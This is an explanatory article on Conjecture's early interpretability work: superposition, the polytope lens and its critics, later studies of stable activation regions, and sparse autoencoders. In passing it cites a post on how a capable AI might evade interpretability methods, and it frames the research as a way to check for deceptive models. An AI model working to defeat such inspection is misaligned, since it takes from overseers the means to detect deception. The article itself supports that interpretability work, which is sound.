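# Conjecture's early interpretability research and its turn to cognitive emulation

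## Conjecture and the problem it set out to solve in 2022

Conjecture is a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Much of its early research was in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its researchers proposed a geometric description of networks, the polytope lens, and showed early on that a simple tool, the sparse autoencoder, can separate concepts that a network stores on top of one another. In February 2023 the company announced a new main agenda called cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI from bounded parts that people can understand. Many of the interpretability researchers then left.

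Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) dates the company's formation to March 2022, with three founders and five early employees, but critics who reviewed the company in 2023 put its founding in late 2021. The earlier date may be when the firm was set up, and the later one when it started work in earnest.

Most of the eight had been independent researchers or had come from EleutherAI, an online volunteer collective that built and openly released large language models. In its April 2022 launch post, Conjecture (2022) said its venture investors included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments firm Stripe; Daniel Gross, Arthur Breitman and Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The founders chose a for-profit company that sold products because they thought it would let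 them raise money quickly and still leave researchers free to follow an idea for years. They kept complete control of the firm.

The launch post set out three lines of research. The first was a new way of thinking about language models, as simulators of many text-producing processes rather than agents with goals. The second was the history and philosophy of alignment, including ideas the field had dropped too early. The third was "scalable mechanistic interpretability", meaning methods whose insights would carry over to models with many billions of parameters. Outside interpretability, the company's most visible work that year was the essay *Simulators* and an incubator for independent alignment researchers called Refine, which ran for one cohort of five.

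Conjecture's examples of the interpretability work it had in mind included finding and editing the facts stored in a language model, training one model to label another's neurons, and studying how models learn from examples in a prompt. By the autumn, the team was focused on a more basic question that none of these addresses: what are the parts of a network that should be labelled?

### Neurons, features and directions

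A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, which becomes the input to the next layer. A neuron is the unit that produces one number in that output. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The most common function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. So a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 puts out 0.5 for the input (1, 0.5), and 0 for the input (0, 1), where its total is −2. The weights and biases are set by training rather than written by hand, so people have to work out afterwards what they do.

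A layer's activation is the list of numbers it outputs for a given input. A layer of 500 neurons outputs 500 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in that space, such as "dog's nose" or "text in French".

A neural network would be easiest to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. Neuroscientists worked on much the same assumption about the brain for about a century, with some success. They found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches. Artificial networks also have neurons that respond to a single feature, which are called monosemantic. InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have often studied, has neurons in its early layers that respond to curves and little else.

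Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows the images that most strongly activate neuron 233 in inception5a, a late layer of InceptionV1. Some show dogs' noses, others show metal poles, and some may show boats. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to prepositions. Someone who had seen only the dog pictures and labelled neuron 233 a nose detector would misinterpret its response to a metal pole.

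One way around this is to read directions instead of individual neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, treated as one axis in activation space. A single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on that neuron. The strength of a feature is measured by multiplying each neuron's output by its weight in the feature's direction and adding the results (a dot product). Researchers had good evidence that directions are often meaningful. In models that represent words as vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each have their own direction.

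If a layer has at least as many neurons as features, each feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. The features can then be read without interfering with one another, and neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions are not aligned with them. Finding those directions would in principle solve the problem. But a layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles, and there are many more than 500 things worth representing.

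### Three features in two dimensions

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. For example, a layer with two dimensions can store three features, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 from the origin, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows. In coordinates, A is (1, 0), B is (−½, √3/2) and C is (−½, −√3/2). The layer stores an input as the sum of the arrows for the features that are present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Taking the dot product of this stored point with a feature's arrow, then applying ReLU, reads that feature back.

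The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −½. Each feature therefore lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength, an unwanted effect called interference. The table shows this effect when each feature present has strength 1.

| Features present | Stored point | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
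| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the scheme works perfectly, because ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. With two present at equal strength, each reads at half its true strength. Unequal strengths can be worse. If A is at 1 and B is at 0.4, the readings are 0.8 and −0.1, so the network loses B entirely. With all three present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

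Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present half the time, independently of the others. Then 57% of the inputs that contain any feature contain two or more, so errors are frequent. If each feature is present one time in a hundred, that share drops to about 1%. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that they are usually absent.

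ReLU matters just as much, because in a purely linear network the two readings of −½ would remain as errors whenever A appeared alone. Later layers can use the same thresholding to tell overlapping meanings apart. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If a "car" neuron in a later layer adds the two together and has a threshold that neither can reach alone, it switches on for car wheels and stays off for the rest.

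### Why superposition became the central problem

Before 2022, researchers had already proposed superposition for word vectors and for polysemantic neurons in image models. This was hard to test on a real network because nobody has a list of the features the network is supposed to contain. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic published on 14 September, avoided this problem by using invented features.

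Their data were lists of n numbers, each number standing for one feature. A feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list x into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns are the features' directions, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, h is the compressed activation and b is a list of biases. Training penalised the squared difference between x and x′, with a heavier penalty for features the experimenters had marked as important. The three arrows above show this model with n = 3, m = 2 and no bias.

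In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions. A version without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen, no matter how sparse the data was. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always present. But as the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones at angles to each other, starting with the less important ones. It often put two features in one dimension by pointing them in opposite directions.

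When all features were equally important and equally sparse, the network arranged their arrows in regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues calculated each feature's share of a dimension by dividing the squared length of its arrow by the sum of the squared overlaps between its direction and every arrow, including its own. In a triangle, each feature's share is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two-thirds, so the three features together use exactly two dimensions. Each feature in an opposite pair gets a half, and each of five features arranged in a pentagon gets two-fifths. Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so some of the interference is positive and ReLU alone cannot remove it. The trained network adds a small negative bias to remove this interference and lengthens its arrows to compensate.

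Networks can also compute with features in superposition, not just store them. In another experiment, a network had to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, which would cover 20 features. When the data was sparse enough, the trained network represented more features than it had neurons and still computed a useful approximation.

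These results come from very small networks and invented data. The Anthropic team expected superposition itself to carry over to real models, but was much less sure about the tidy geometry. The argument that superposition does carry over is indirect but fairly strong. Language models store information about people whose names probably appear less than once in a million words or word fragments, and this kind of sparsity favours superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space also grows exponentially with its dimension, so a large model would have far more room for superposition than a two-dimensional space does.

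Interpretability researchers cared so much about superposition because of its consequences for safety. They would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive its users. Elhage and colleagues thought the best hope was a complete list of the model's features, since only a complete list would let researchers claim that no feature of a certain kind takes part in a certain computation. If a network has no superposition and its features line up with its neurons, researchers can make that list by going through the neurons one by one. With superposition, the network has more features than neurons, so this method fails. Removing the directions of features already found does not help, because that damages other features whose directions overlap with them.

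They saw two basic solutions, which might be combined. Developers could train models without superposition. This is easy in the toy setting, but a real model would probably have to be larger to perform as well, because superposition lets a network behave like a larger one. Or researchers could take an ordinary trained model and search its activations for the overlapping directions.

By then the field had grown but was still small. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) listed five organisations working on the subject: Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Conjecture published its first answer to the problem, the polytope lens, nine days after the Anthropic study, and in it questioned whether directions were the right unit of analysis. In its sparse autoencoder work that December, Conjecture accepted directions as the unit and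 tried to find them.

LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page, an index on the forum where the company cross-posted much of its research, lists 59 posts by or about it. The main interpretability pieces up to early 2023 were these:

- July 2022: Lee Sharkey's post on how a capable AI might get round future interpretability methods.
- 23 September 2022: the polytope lens, by Black and colleagues.
- 16 November 2022: *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a summary of discussions among researchers.
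- November 2022: *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, by Beren Millidge and Sid Black.
- December 2022: *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, Eric Winsor's study of a normalising step in language models.
- December 2022: *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report.
- 4 January 2023: Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), the first of a series on unexplained regularities in language models.

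## The polytope lens: describing a network by its linear regions

Black and colleagues had two objections to treating directions as the basic parts of a network. The first was that directions, like neurons, become polysemantic when features are in superposition. The second concerned scale. On the usual view, an activation's direction determines its meaning and its length determines only the strength, so multiplying every number in the activation by the same constant should not change the meaning.

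In a purely linear network, scaling a hidden layer's activations would make the scores for the different classes grow or shrink together, so the highest would stay the highest. In InceptionV1, the top class can change. The Conjecture team scaled up the hidden activations produced by a photograph of a cougar and passed them through the rest of the network, which now classified the image as a cheetah. Scaling can push later neurons above or below their thresholds, which changes the direction of the activations further along.

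The team found that the classes they reached in this way were often, though not always, related to the original, as a cheetah is to another big cat. They took this as evidence that directions capture something real. But they argued that the directions view didn't specify the range of activations within which a direction has its usual meaning, and outside which the model's behaviour is harder to predict. They looked for that range in the geometry of ReLU.

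### How ReLU neurons divide a space

A layer with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the idea:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

The first neuron is on wherever x1 is greater than 1 and off elsewhere, so the line x1 = 1 cuts the plane of possible inputs in two. The second neuron cuts the plane along the line x1 + x2 = 2. A neuron's weights set the tilt of its line, and its bias sets the position. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

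The two lines make four regions. Each is a polytope, a shape with flat sides that may extend infinitely in some directions. Inside a polytope no neuron switches on or off, so the layer applies one affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Each polytope has a spline code, which has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

| Spline code | Region | Output (h1, h2) |
|---|---|---|
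| 00 | x1 < 1 and x1 + x2 < 2 | (0, 0) |
| 10 | x1 > 1 and x1 + x2 < 2 | (x1 − 1, 0) |
| 01 | x1 < 1 and x1 + x2 > 2 | (0, x1 + x2 − 2) |
| 11 | x1 > 1 and x1 + x2 > 2 | (x1 − 1, x1 + x2 − 2) |

Now take an input that always points the same way, s·(1, 0.2), and change only its scale s.

| s | Input | Spline code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.1) | 00 | (0, 0) |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 0.3) | 10 | (0.5, 0) |
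| 2.5 | (2.5, 0.5) | 11 | (1.5, 1.0) |

At the smallest scale there is no output. At the middle scale the output lies along the first axis, and at the largest it has rotated about 34 degrees towards the second. The same mechanism, involving many more neurons, changed the prediction from cougar to cheetah.

The general formula needs one extra piece of notation. Let D1 be the table of numbers that has the first layer's spline code along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying by D1 keeps the neurons that are on and wipes out the others. D2 does the same for the second layer. For every input x in a given polytope, a two-layer ReLU network computes

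f(x) = D2(W2 D1(W1x + b1) + b2) = Ax + c

where A = D2 W2 D1 W1 and c = D2(W2 D1 b1 + b2). A and c stay the same throughout the polytope and change at its edge. In principle one could replace the whole network with a very long list of polytopes, each with its own A and c.

Later layers add boundaries that bend. Suppose a third neuron takes the first two as inputs and computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). Its boundary is h1 + h2 = 1, which is a straight line in terms of h1 and h2 but has three straight pieces in terms of the original inputs. It runs along x1 = 2 in the region with code 10, turns at (2, 0) to follow 2x1 + x2 = 4 through region 11, and turns again at (1, 2) to follow x1 + x2 = 3 through region 01. Both corners lie on first-layer boundaries.

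A spline code can cover any run of consecutive layers. It identifies a region in the input space of the first layer in the run and records the path an activation takes through all of them. Two polytopes that share a side have codes that differ in one digit, because crossing the side switches a single neuron on or off. Black and colleagues reasoned that the polytopes' affine functions should therefore be similar, unless that neuron has unusually large weights. The number of digits in which two codes differ, called the Hamming distance, is then a rough measure of how differently the network treats two inputs. On this basis they proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar functions, and they compared single polytopes to atoms and these groups to molecules.

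Little of the geometry was new. Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton had described ReLU networks as collections of linear regions in 2010, and in 2015 another group clustered the codes of a small network that classified handwritten digits. Conjecture's team leaned most heavily on Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, who had connected neural networks to splines, functions that approximate a complicated curve by joining simple pieces. An affine spline is a division of the input space into regions with one affine function for each. In a max-affine spline, there is no need to work out which region an input is in, because the right piece is always the highest:

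z(x) = max over r of (a_r · x + b_r)

A ReLU neuron is a max-affine spline with two pieces, one of them flat at zero: ReLU(w · x + b) = max(0, w · x + b). A layer of these neurons is a max-affine spline operator, and a deep network is a chain of such operators. This description appealed to Conjecture because it is exact for ReLU networks. It was unclear whether it would also be useful, since polytopes are much harder to think about than directions.

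### Testing the three predictions

Black and colleagues first predicted that a polysemantic direction would overlap several regions that each have a single meaning. To find such regions, they used HDBSCAN, a program that groups nearby points, on activations from InceptionV1 and GPT2-small. Most of the groups had one theme, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. The team then discarded the sizes of the activations, grouped the spline codes alone by Hamming distance, and again found coherent themes. One early cluster in GPT2-small held "http" and "https", and later ones held decimal points, references to figures and tables, and spans of time. They labelled a less convincing cluster "words followed by commas", but questioned whether it was really about something else.

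The single-meaning clusters are unsurprising. Networks compute approximately smooth functions, so they tend to treat inputs with nearby activations similarly, and the paper gives this as the reason to expect such clusters. Only the clustering of codes uses polytopes, and because a long code confines an activation to a small region, it groups the data by much the same information as the clustering of raw activations.

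A reader on the AI Alignment Forum, where the work first appeared, pointed out that the prediction concerned only a single direction, but Conjecture had clustered whole activation vectors. The direct test would be to measure every activation along one polysemantic direction and see whether the resulting numbers fall into meaningful groups.

The experiment that came closest to this gave evidence against the strongest form of the idea. The team ran non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes data as sums of a fixed number of directions (here 64), on activations from layer 4 of GPT2-small. They then compared each direction with the spline-code clusters to see which clusters held the activations most closely aligned with it. The directions were largely monosemantic, whereas they might have changed meaning from region to region if polytopes were what mattered. The same procedure found monosemantic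 directions in InceptionV1. Some directions evidently keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer.

The second prediction was that networks place more boundaries between things they need to tell apart. The evidence for this one is better because there is a proper control. For pairs of images, the team divided the Hamming distance between the two spline codes by the ordinary distance between the two activations. The division is needed because images of different classes produce activations that are further apart, and a longer line crosses more boundaries however they are arranged. In the toy network above, the inputs at s = 0.5 and s = 2.5 lie 2.04 apart and their codes differ in two digits, which gives a density of 0.98.

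In trained InceptionV1, polytope boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was statistically significant (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and an untrained copy of the network did not show the lower density within classes. The difference was small, however, and the low p-value partly reflects the number of image pairs. The difference grew towards the output, as the team expected, because two pictures of dogs may not share lines or curves but will both contain fur and a face.

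The researchers also estimated the density of boundaries along a path from one image's activation to another's, sampling 150 random points around each position. In an example from an early layer, inception3a, density was highest in the middle, where the network's answer passed through several other classes, but the trend was weak. Averaged over 200 such paths per layer, density rose about halfway in the early layers, while the later layers showed a decline and a flatter curve. A two-dimensional map of a late layer, on a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 points, was densest between the three images that defined it. These results suggest that training moves boundaries towards places where classes differ, but they give much less support to reading an individual boundary as the edge of a concept. Hamming distance also counts every neuron equally, whether or not it affects the answer.

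The third prediction was about the cougar again. If polytopes mark out where a direction keeps its meaning, a scaled activation should change class as it passes through a region dense with boundaries. Black and colleagues scaled activations in inception3a up and down and plotted boundary density alongside the class scores. When they scaled activations down, boundary density peaked about halfway between the original activation and zero. When they scaled them up, the activations crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the class still changed many times.

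They concluded that polytopes show only the inner limit of a direction's valid range. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the same peak appeared when they used random noise in place of a real activation. A dense shell therefore seems to surround the origin in every direction, meaningful or not. Untrained networks lacked the peak, but the team could not compare this with class changes, because the predicted class in their untrained copy never changed at any scale. They attributed that to a quirk of the model.

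The toy example shows how a network's predicted class can change without the input crossing a polytope boundary. Beyond s = 1.67, both neurons are on and the output is (s − 1, 1.2s − 2). The first number is larger up to s = 5, and the second is larger after that. A classifier that picked the larger output would therefore change its answer at s = 5, inside a single polytope. This happens because the constant c in Ax + c affects the output's direction a lot when x is small and very little when x is large, so the direction keeps changing as the input grows. Black and colleagues expected directions to be unaffected by scale within a polytope, but this is strictly true only where c is zero.

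### The dispute over what polytopes add

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised two objections on the forum. One concerned LayerNorm, a step that rescales an activation to a roughly fixed length before each block of a transformer reads it. The amount of rescaling depends on everything the activation contains. Rescaling preserves a feature that is a direction, but if a feature is a polytope, a strong unrelated feature could change the rescaling enough to move the activation into a different polytope. Nanda thought this should push models strongly towards meaningful directions.

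The authors agreed that this seemed reasonable and said they had not thought much about LayerNorm. They added that a network can have both. If every boundary passes through the origin, each polytope is an infinite cone, so polytopes are practically directions. This happens in the toy network when the two constants are removed. The input s·(1, 0.2) then gives (s, 1.2s), which points the same way for every positive s. Another commenter thought that some GPT-2 models have one very large direction that might preserve information about scale through the normalisation.

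The authors also told Nanda that polytopes matter only where a perfectly linear account falls short. They argued that every layer is still nonlinear, so explanations would probably have to deal with the nonlinearity somewhere. Nanda's other objection was that this reply seemed to treat the directions view as an assumption that networks are linear, which he did not recognise. In the view interpretability researchers actually held, directions are what one reads after a nonlinearity has been applied. The nonlinearity turns one set of meaningful directions into another, whereas a purely linear function could only mix the old ones. Researchers therefore have to explain how the nonlinearity does this, and Nanda gave as an example his own analysis of a network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces.

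From this standpoint, h1 and h2 are read separately in the toy network. h1 measures how far x1 exceeds 1, and h2 measures how far x1 + x2 exceeds 2. At s = 2.5, a second property is present that was absent at s = 1.5. The output changes direction because the layer has computed this property, so the change doesn't show a problem with describing the network by directions.

Nanda also observed that every ReLU network, including one with random weights, divides its input space into polytopes. The existence of polytopes is therefore no evidence that they make a trained network easier to understand, which is the claim worth defending.

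The untrained controls address only part of this objection, by showing that the difference in density between classes appears only after training. Settling the matter would have required using polytopes to explain a behaviour that researchers could not explain with directions, and the 2022 experiments did not attempt that.

A commenter raised a further difficulty, using photographs as an example. People want features they can combine, so that "duck" and "taken on a sunny day" together give a duck on a sunny day. Directions can be combined more or less by adding them, but it was unclear how to combine polytopes. A cluster of polytopes might stand for ducks on sunny days, but nothing in it separates the duck from the sunshine. Ten independent yes-or-no properties need only ten directions, whereas covering every combination takes 1,024 clusters.

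The authors called this one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. They suggested looking for directions in the space of spline codes, so that a feature would be a pattern of neurons switching on and off across several layers. However, they expected these patterns to interfere with one another and did not know how to get around this. They also noted that clustering is the extreme case of a sparse description, with many possible features but only one active at a time. It would be better to allow several to be active at once. Sparse autoencoders address this problem, and Conjecture turned to them within three months.

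### Too many regions, and soft edges

Each extra neuron can cut every existing region in two, so n neurons can make up to 2ⁿ polytopes. The true number is often lower. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, not eight, and a hundred lines make at most 5,051, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. The count is so much lower because a plane has only two dimensions, whereas the input space of the InceptionV1 layer that Conjecture mapped has 40,768. Spline codes identify polytopes without a full list, which is why the team worked with clusters of codes. However, the codes don't explain the polytopes, and listing every polytope would soon exhaust the available computing power.

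Another problem is that language models, including GPT-2, mostly use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which resembles ReLU with the corner rounded off. A GELU neuron has no exact point at which it turns on, so the regions have blurred edges and are not really polytopes. The spline codes that Conjecture computed for GPT-2 record whether each neuron was above a threshold, which is a reasonable approximation but loses the exactness that made the theory attractive.

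Balestriero and Baraniuk had already extended their framework to smooth activation functions by making the code probabilistic. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, but a smooth one is in each state with some probability, and its output is the average of the two states' affine functions, weighted by those probabilities. GELU, for example, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. At z = 1 that probability is 84%, so the output is 0.84 where ReLU would give 1. At z = 0.1 it is 54%, so the neuron is about half on. A list of such probabilities no longer identifies a single region with a single affine function.

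Attention, which moves information between words in a transformer, was even harder to describe this way because it multiplies activations from different positions together. The regions at one position therefore depend on the words at all earlier positions. Black and colleagues left this as an open question.

### Larger regions in language models

The most direct follow-ups to the idea that regions matter were experiments that did not start from polytopes. In an *Interim research report* on GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gradually moved an activation from its value for one text to its value for another and watched the output. For dissimilar texts, the output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. Researchers named the flat stretches activation plateaus.

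Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied the same effect in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair of prompts, they moved in steps from one prompt's activation after the first layer to the other's, and measured how far the final activation had moved. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the jump in this distance was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. In freshly initialised models, the distance grew almost linearly. Nanda's objection about random networks therefore doesn't apply to these regions, because they exist only as a result of training.

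Stable regions are also far bigger than polytopes. A path between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B typically crossed one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign. This is evidence against the single polytope as a unit of meaning, and some support for Conjecture's hunch that meaning belongs to large groups of polytopes. It is less clear how much meaning these particular regions carry. The prompt pairs with the smoothest paths consistently ended in the same token, and those with the sharpest jumps ended in different ones, so a region this soon after the first layer may reflect little more than the prompt's last word.

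Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, and Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, both found that the plateaus come mainly from the feedforward layers, which are made of ordinary neurons. Finlayson and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around circles, which kept their length constant, and measured how much the following layers stretched or squeezed each part of the circle. Activations from real text sat in squeezed areas, or basins, with stretched barriers between them. Imitation activations with the same averages and variances mostly shared one basin. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from imitation pairs with a score of 0.94 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing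 and 1 is perfect.

The basins correspond to behaviour in at least some cases. A Llama model's activations lay in one basin when it answered a harmless question and in another when it refused a harmful request. Pushing the first token of a harmless answer into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse. The team also tried to make a model switch from English to Chinese by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Adjusting the vector's strength each time so that the activation landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin worked somewhat better than the best fixed strength. On web text outside Wikipedia, it reduced the share of tokens that were clearly not Chinese from 8.2% to 6.6%. This result is more useful than anything the 2022 experiments produced, and it doesn't require spline codes. Because the circles hold length constant, it also shows regions that differ in angle, which is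 compatible with Nanda's point about normalisation.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that directions still matter in this picture. If a model stores features in superposition and computes with them, it should generally suppress small disturbances but respond to those aligned with a real feature. They tested this by rotating activations in an early layer towards a candidate feature, such as the difference between "He ran home" and "She ran home", and recording the angle at which the plateau ended. Then they rotated towards mixtures of two candidates.

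Their measure is an exponent, p. For two features of equal sensitivity, p = 2 means that a half-and-half mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either feature alone, so the pure directions have no special status. A higher p means that the mixture breaks it at a larger angle. They measured about 2.3 for features of this kind across six models, and about 2 for random directions. At 2.3, the sine of the angle is about 5% larger for an even mixture than for either feature alone (a factor of 2 to the power (1/2 − 1/2.3)). The effect is small but was present in every model. It favours the view, which both sides of the 2022 dispute were moving towards, that a language model has stable regions and that some directions lead out of them more easily than others.

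*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) made regions into a working tool. It describes a model's activations as up to 32,000 overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and ten directions of variation. An activation is then the centre of its cloud plus an offset within it. One cloud in Llama-3.1-8B covers genres of fiction, and its internal directions separate fantasy from television and from spy stories. The method is close to Conjecture's clustering but partly fills one of its gaps, because the offset describes differences inside a region.

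Human judges could make sense of 96% of each cloud-based description by weight, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. This comparison slightly favours the clouds because their descriptions had only two parts, and the judges assessed these differently from the many parts of a sparse autoencoder's description. In steering tests, the cloud centres outperformed sparse autoencoder features in most settings, but prompting the model outperformed both. The regions here are statistical summaries of where activations fall, without reference to which neurons are on.

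### Where exact polytopes remain in use

Few people now use polytopes themselves as units of explanation. The clearest case is *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026), which explains the decisions of small ReLU networks that control machines and are much smaller than language models. Woods, Ryan and Alexander run the network on an input, read off the spline code and write out the inequalities that define the polytope containing that input. The preferred action can change inside a polytope, as it does at s = 5 in the toy example, so they add inequalities that require the chosen action to score higher than every other. Then they remove every inequality that the others make redundant. The remaining inequalities explain exactly why the network chose that action, in terms of limits on the inputs.

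To answer "why not that action?", they move from polytope to neighbouring polytope, switching one neuron at a time, until they reach one where the network would choose the alternative. This avoids listing all the regions, which they consider generally infeasible even for small networks. The explanations are readable because a controller has few inputs and these have names, such as speed or angle. People would learn little from limits on thousands of unnamed activations.

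Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, apply the approach to full-sized language models. They begin at the last layer, where the model gives each token j in its vocabulary the score w_j · h + b_j. The points h at which "dog" scores highest form a region with flat sides, and they define the concept "dog" as that region. A category such as "pet" is a union of regions. They interpret regions in earlier layers by asking which token the model would predict from there if it received no more information from other words. They replace GELU and similar functions with a close piecewise linear approximation.

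The definition is more precise than most accounts of a concept, but its gains so far have been modest. In the model Phi-2, a simple classifier separating animals from plants had an error rate of 11.1% using their regions and 12.1% using an older definition based on vectors, and results varied by about five percentage points between runs. In Gemma-2-2B, the older definition did better. Although polytopes justify the method for reading intermediate layers, the method doesn't need to find any. It runs the remaining layers with the links to other words cut and checks which token scores highest.

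Spline theory has been used more than the polytope lens. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it to study activation values that are far larger than the rest. In *SplInterp* (2025), Budd, Ideami and colleagues, including Balestriero, applied it to sparse autoencoders. In one common type, called TopK, the encoder keeps the K largest entries of a long list and sets the others to zero. The input determines which entries are kept, so a TopK autoencoder also divides its input space into polytopes, with an affine function in each. With four entries and K = 2, there are six possible pairs and so up to six regions.

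Budd and colleagues proved that these regions always form a weighted version of the map made by assigning every point to its nearest centre. They also compared sparse autoencoders with two alternatives. Plain clustering replaces each activation with the centre of its group and is less flexible. A method that chose the best directions separately for each region would rebuild activations more accurately, but its numbers would mean something different in each region. A sparse autoencoder gives up some of that accuracy so that each entry in its list keeps the same direction everywhere. Its spline code records which entries are active, so in this one kind of network, identifying the polytope is equivalent to listing the active features.

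## Recovering features from superposition with sparse autoencoders

On 13 December 2022, less than three months after the polytope paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They assumed that a layer stores its features as overlapping directions and that only a few features are active at a time, then tested whether a sparse autoencoder could find those directions from the activations alone. It could for synthetic data, which slightly surprised them because the method was so simple, but they couldn't tell whether it had worked for a real language model.

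### Why the usual methods find too few directions

Many of the best-known tools for finding directions in data cannot return more directions than the data has dimensions. Principal component analysis, for example, picks the direction along which the data varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on until no dimensions are left. In a layer with 256 dimensions and 512 features, it misses at least half of the features.

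Principal component analysis does badly even on the three features A, B and C from the earlier example, whose arrows lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Suppose every data point contains exactly one feature at strength 1, so the data consists of the three arrow tips. The method returns two directions instead of three. Those two are also arbitrary, because the tips are spaced evenly around the origin and any two perpendicular directions in the plane capture the variation equally well.

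Robert Huben, in *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), described the difficulty in terms of linear algebra. Superposition turns a list of feature strengths into a shorter list of activations. This linear function can't be reversed, because different inputs can give the same output. For example, if three arrows in the plane represent three features and sum to zero, the strengths (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give the origin. Sparsity can remove the ambiguity. If only one feature can be active at a time, and its strength is positive, the outputs lie on three separate half-lines, and each output other than the origin matches one feature at one strength. This would work even for a hundred features in the plane, provided no two arrows pointed the same way.

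It also assumes that somebody already knows the arrows. Huben illustrated the problem of finding them with a game. One player secretly picks three directions at right angles in three-dimensional space, mixes them two at a time, and gives the other player the resulting points. The points lie on three planes, so the second player can find the directions by looking for the lines where the planes meet. Methods that search for this sort of structure are called sparse coding and date back at least to Bruno Olshausen and David Field's work in 1996.

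### The autoencoder and its loss

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Conjecture's had a single hidden layer, usually wider than the input:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Dc

Here x is the activation, a list of d numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds the biases b and applies ReLU, which gives J coefficients, none of them negative. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by one column of D and adds up the results. The columns of D are the dictionary: J directions, each of length 1. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

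L = (1/d)‖x − x′‖² + (α/J)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_J)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the dimensions. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by α. The formula doesn't refer to the true features, but the researchers hoped that the columns of D would come to match them.

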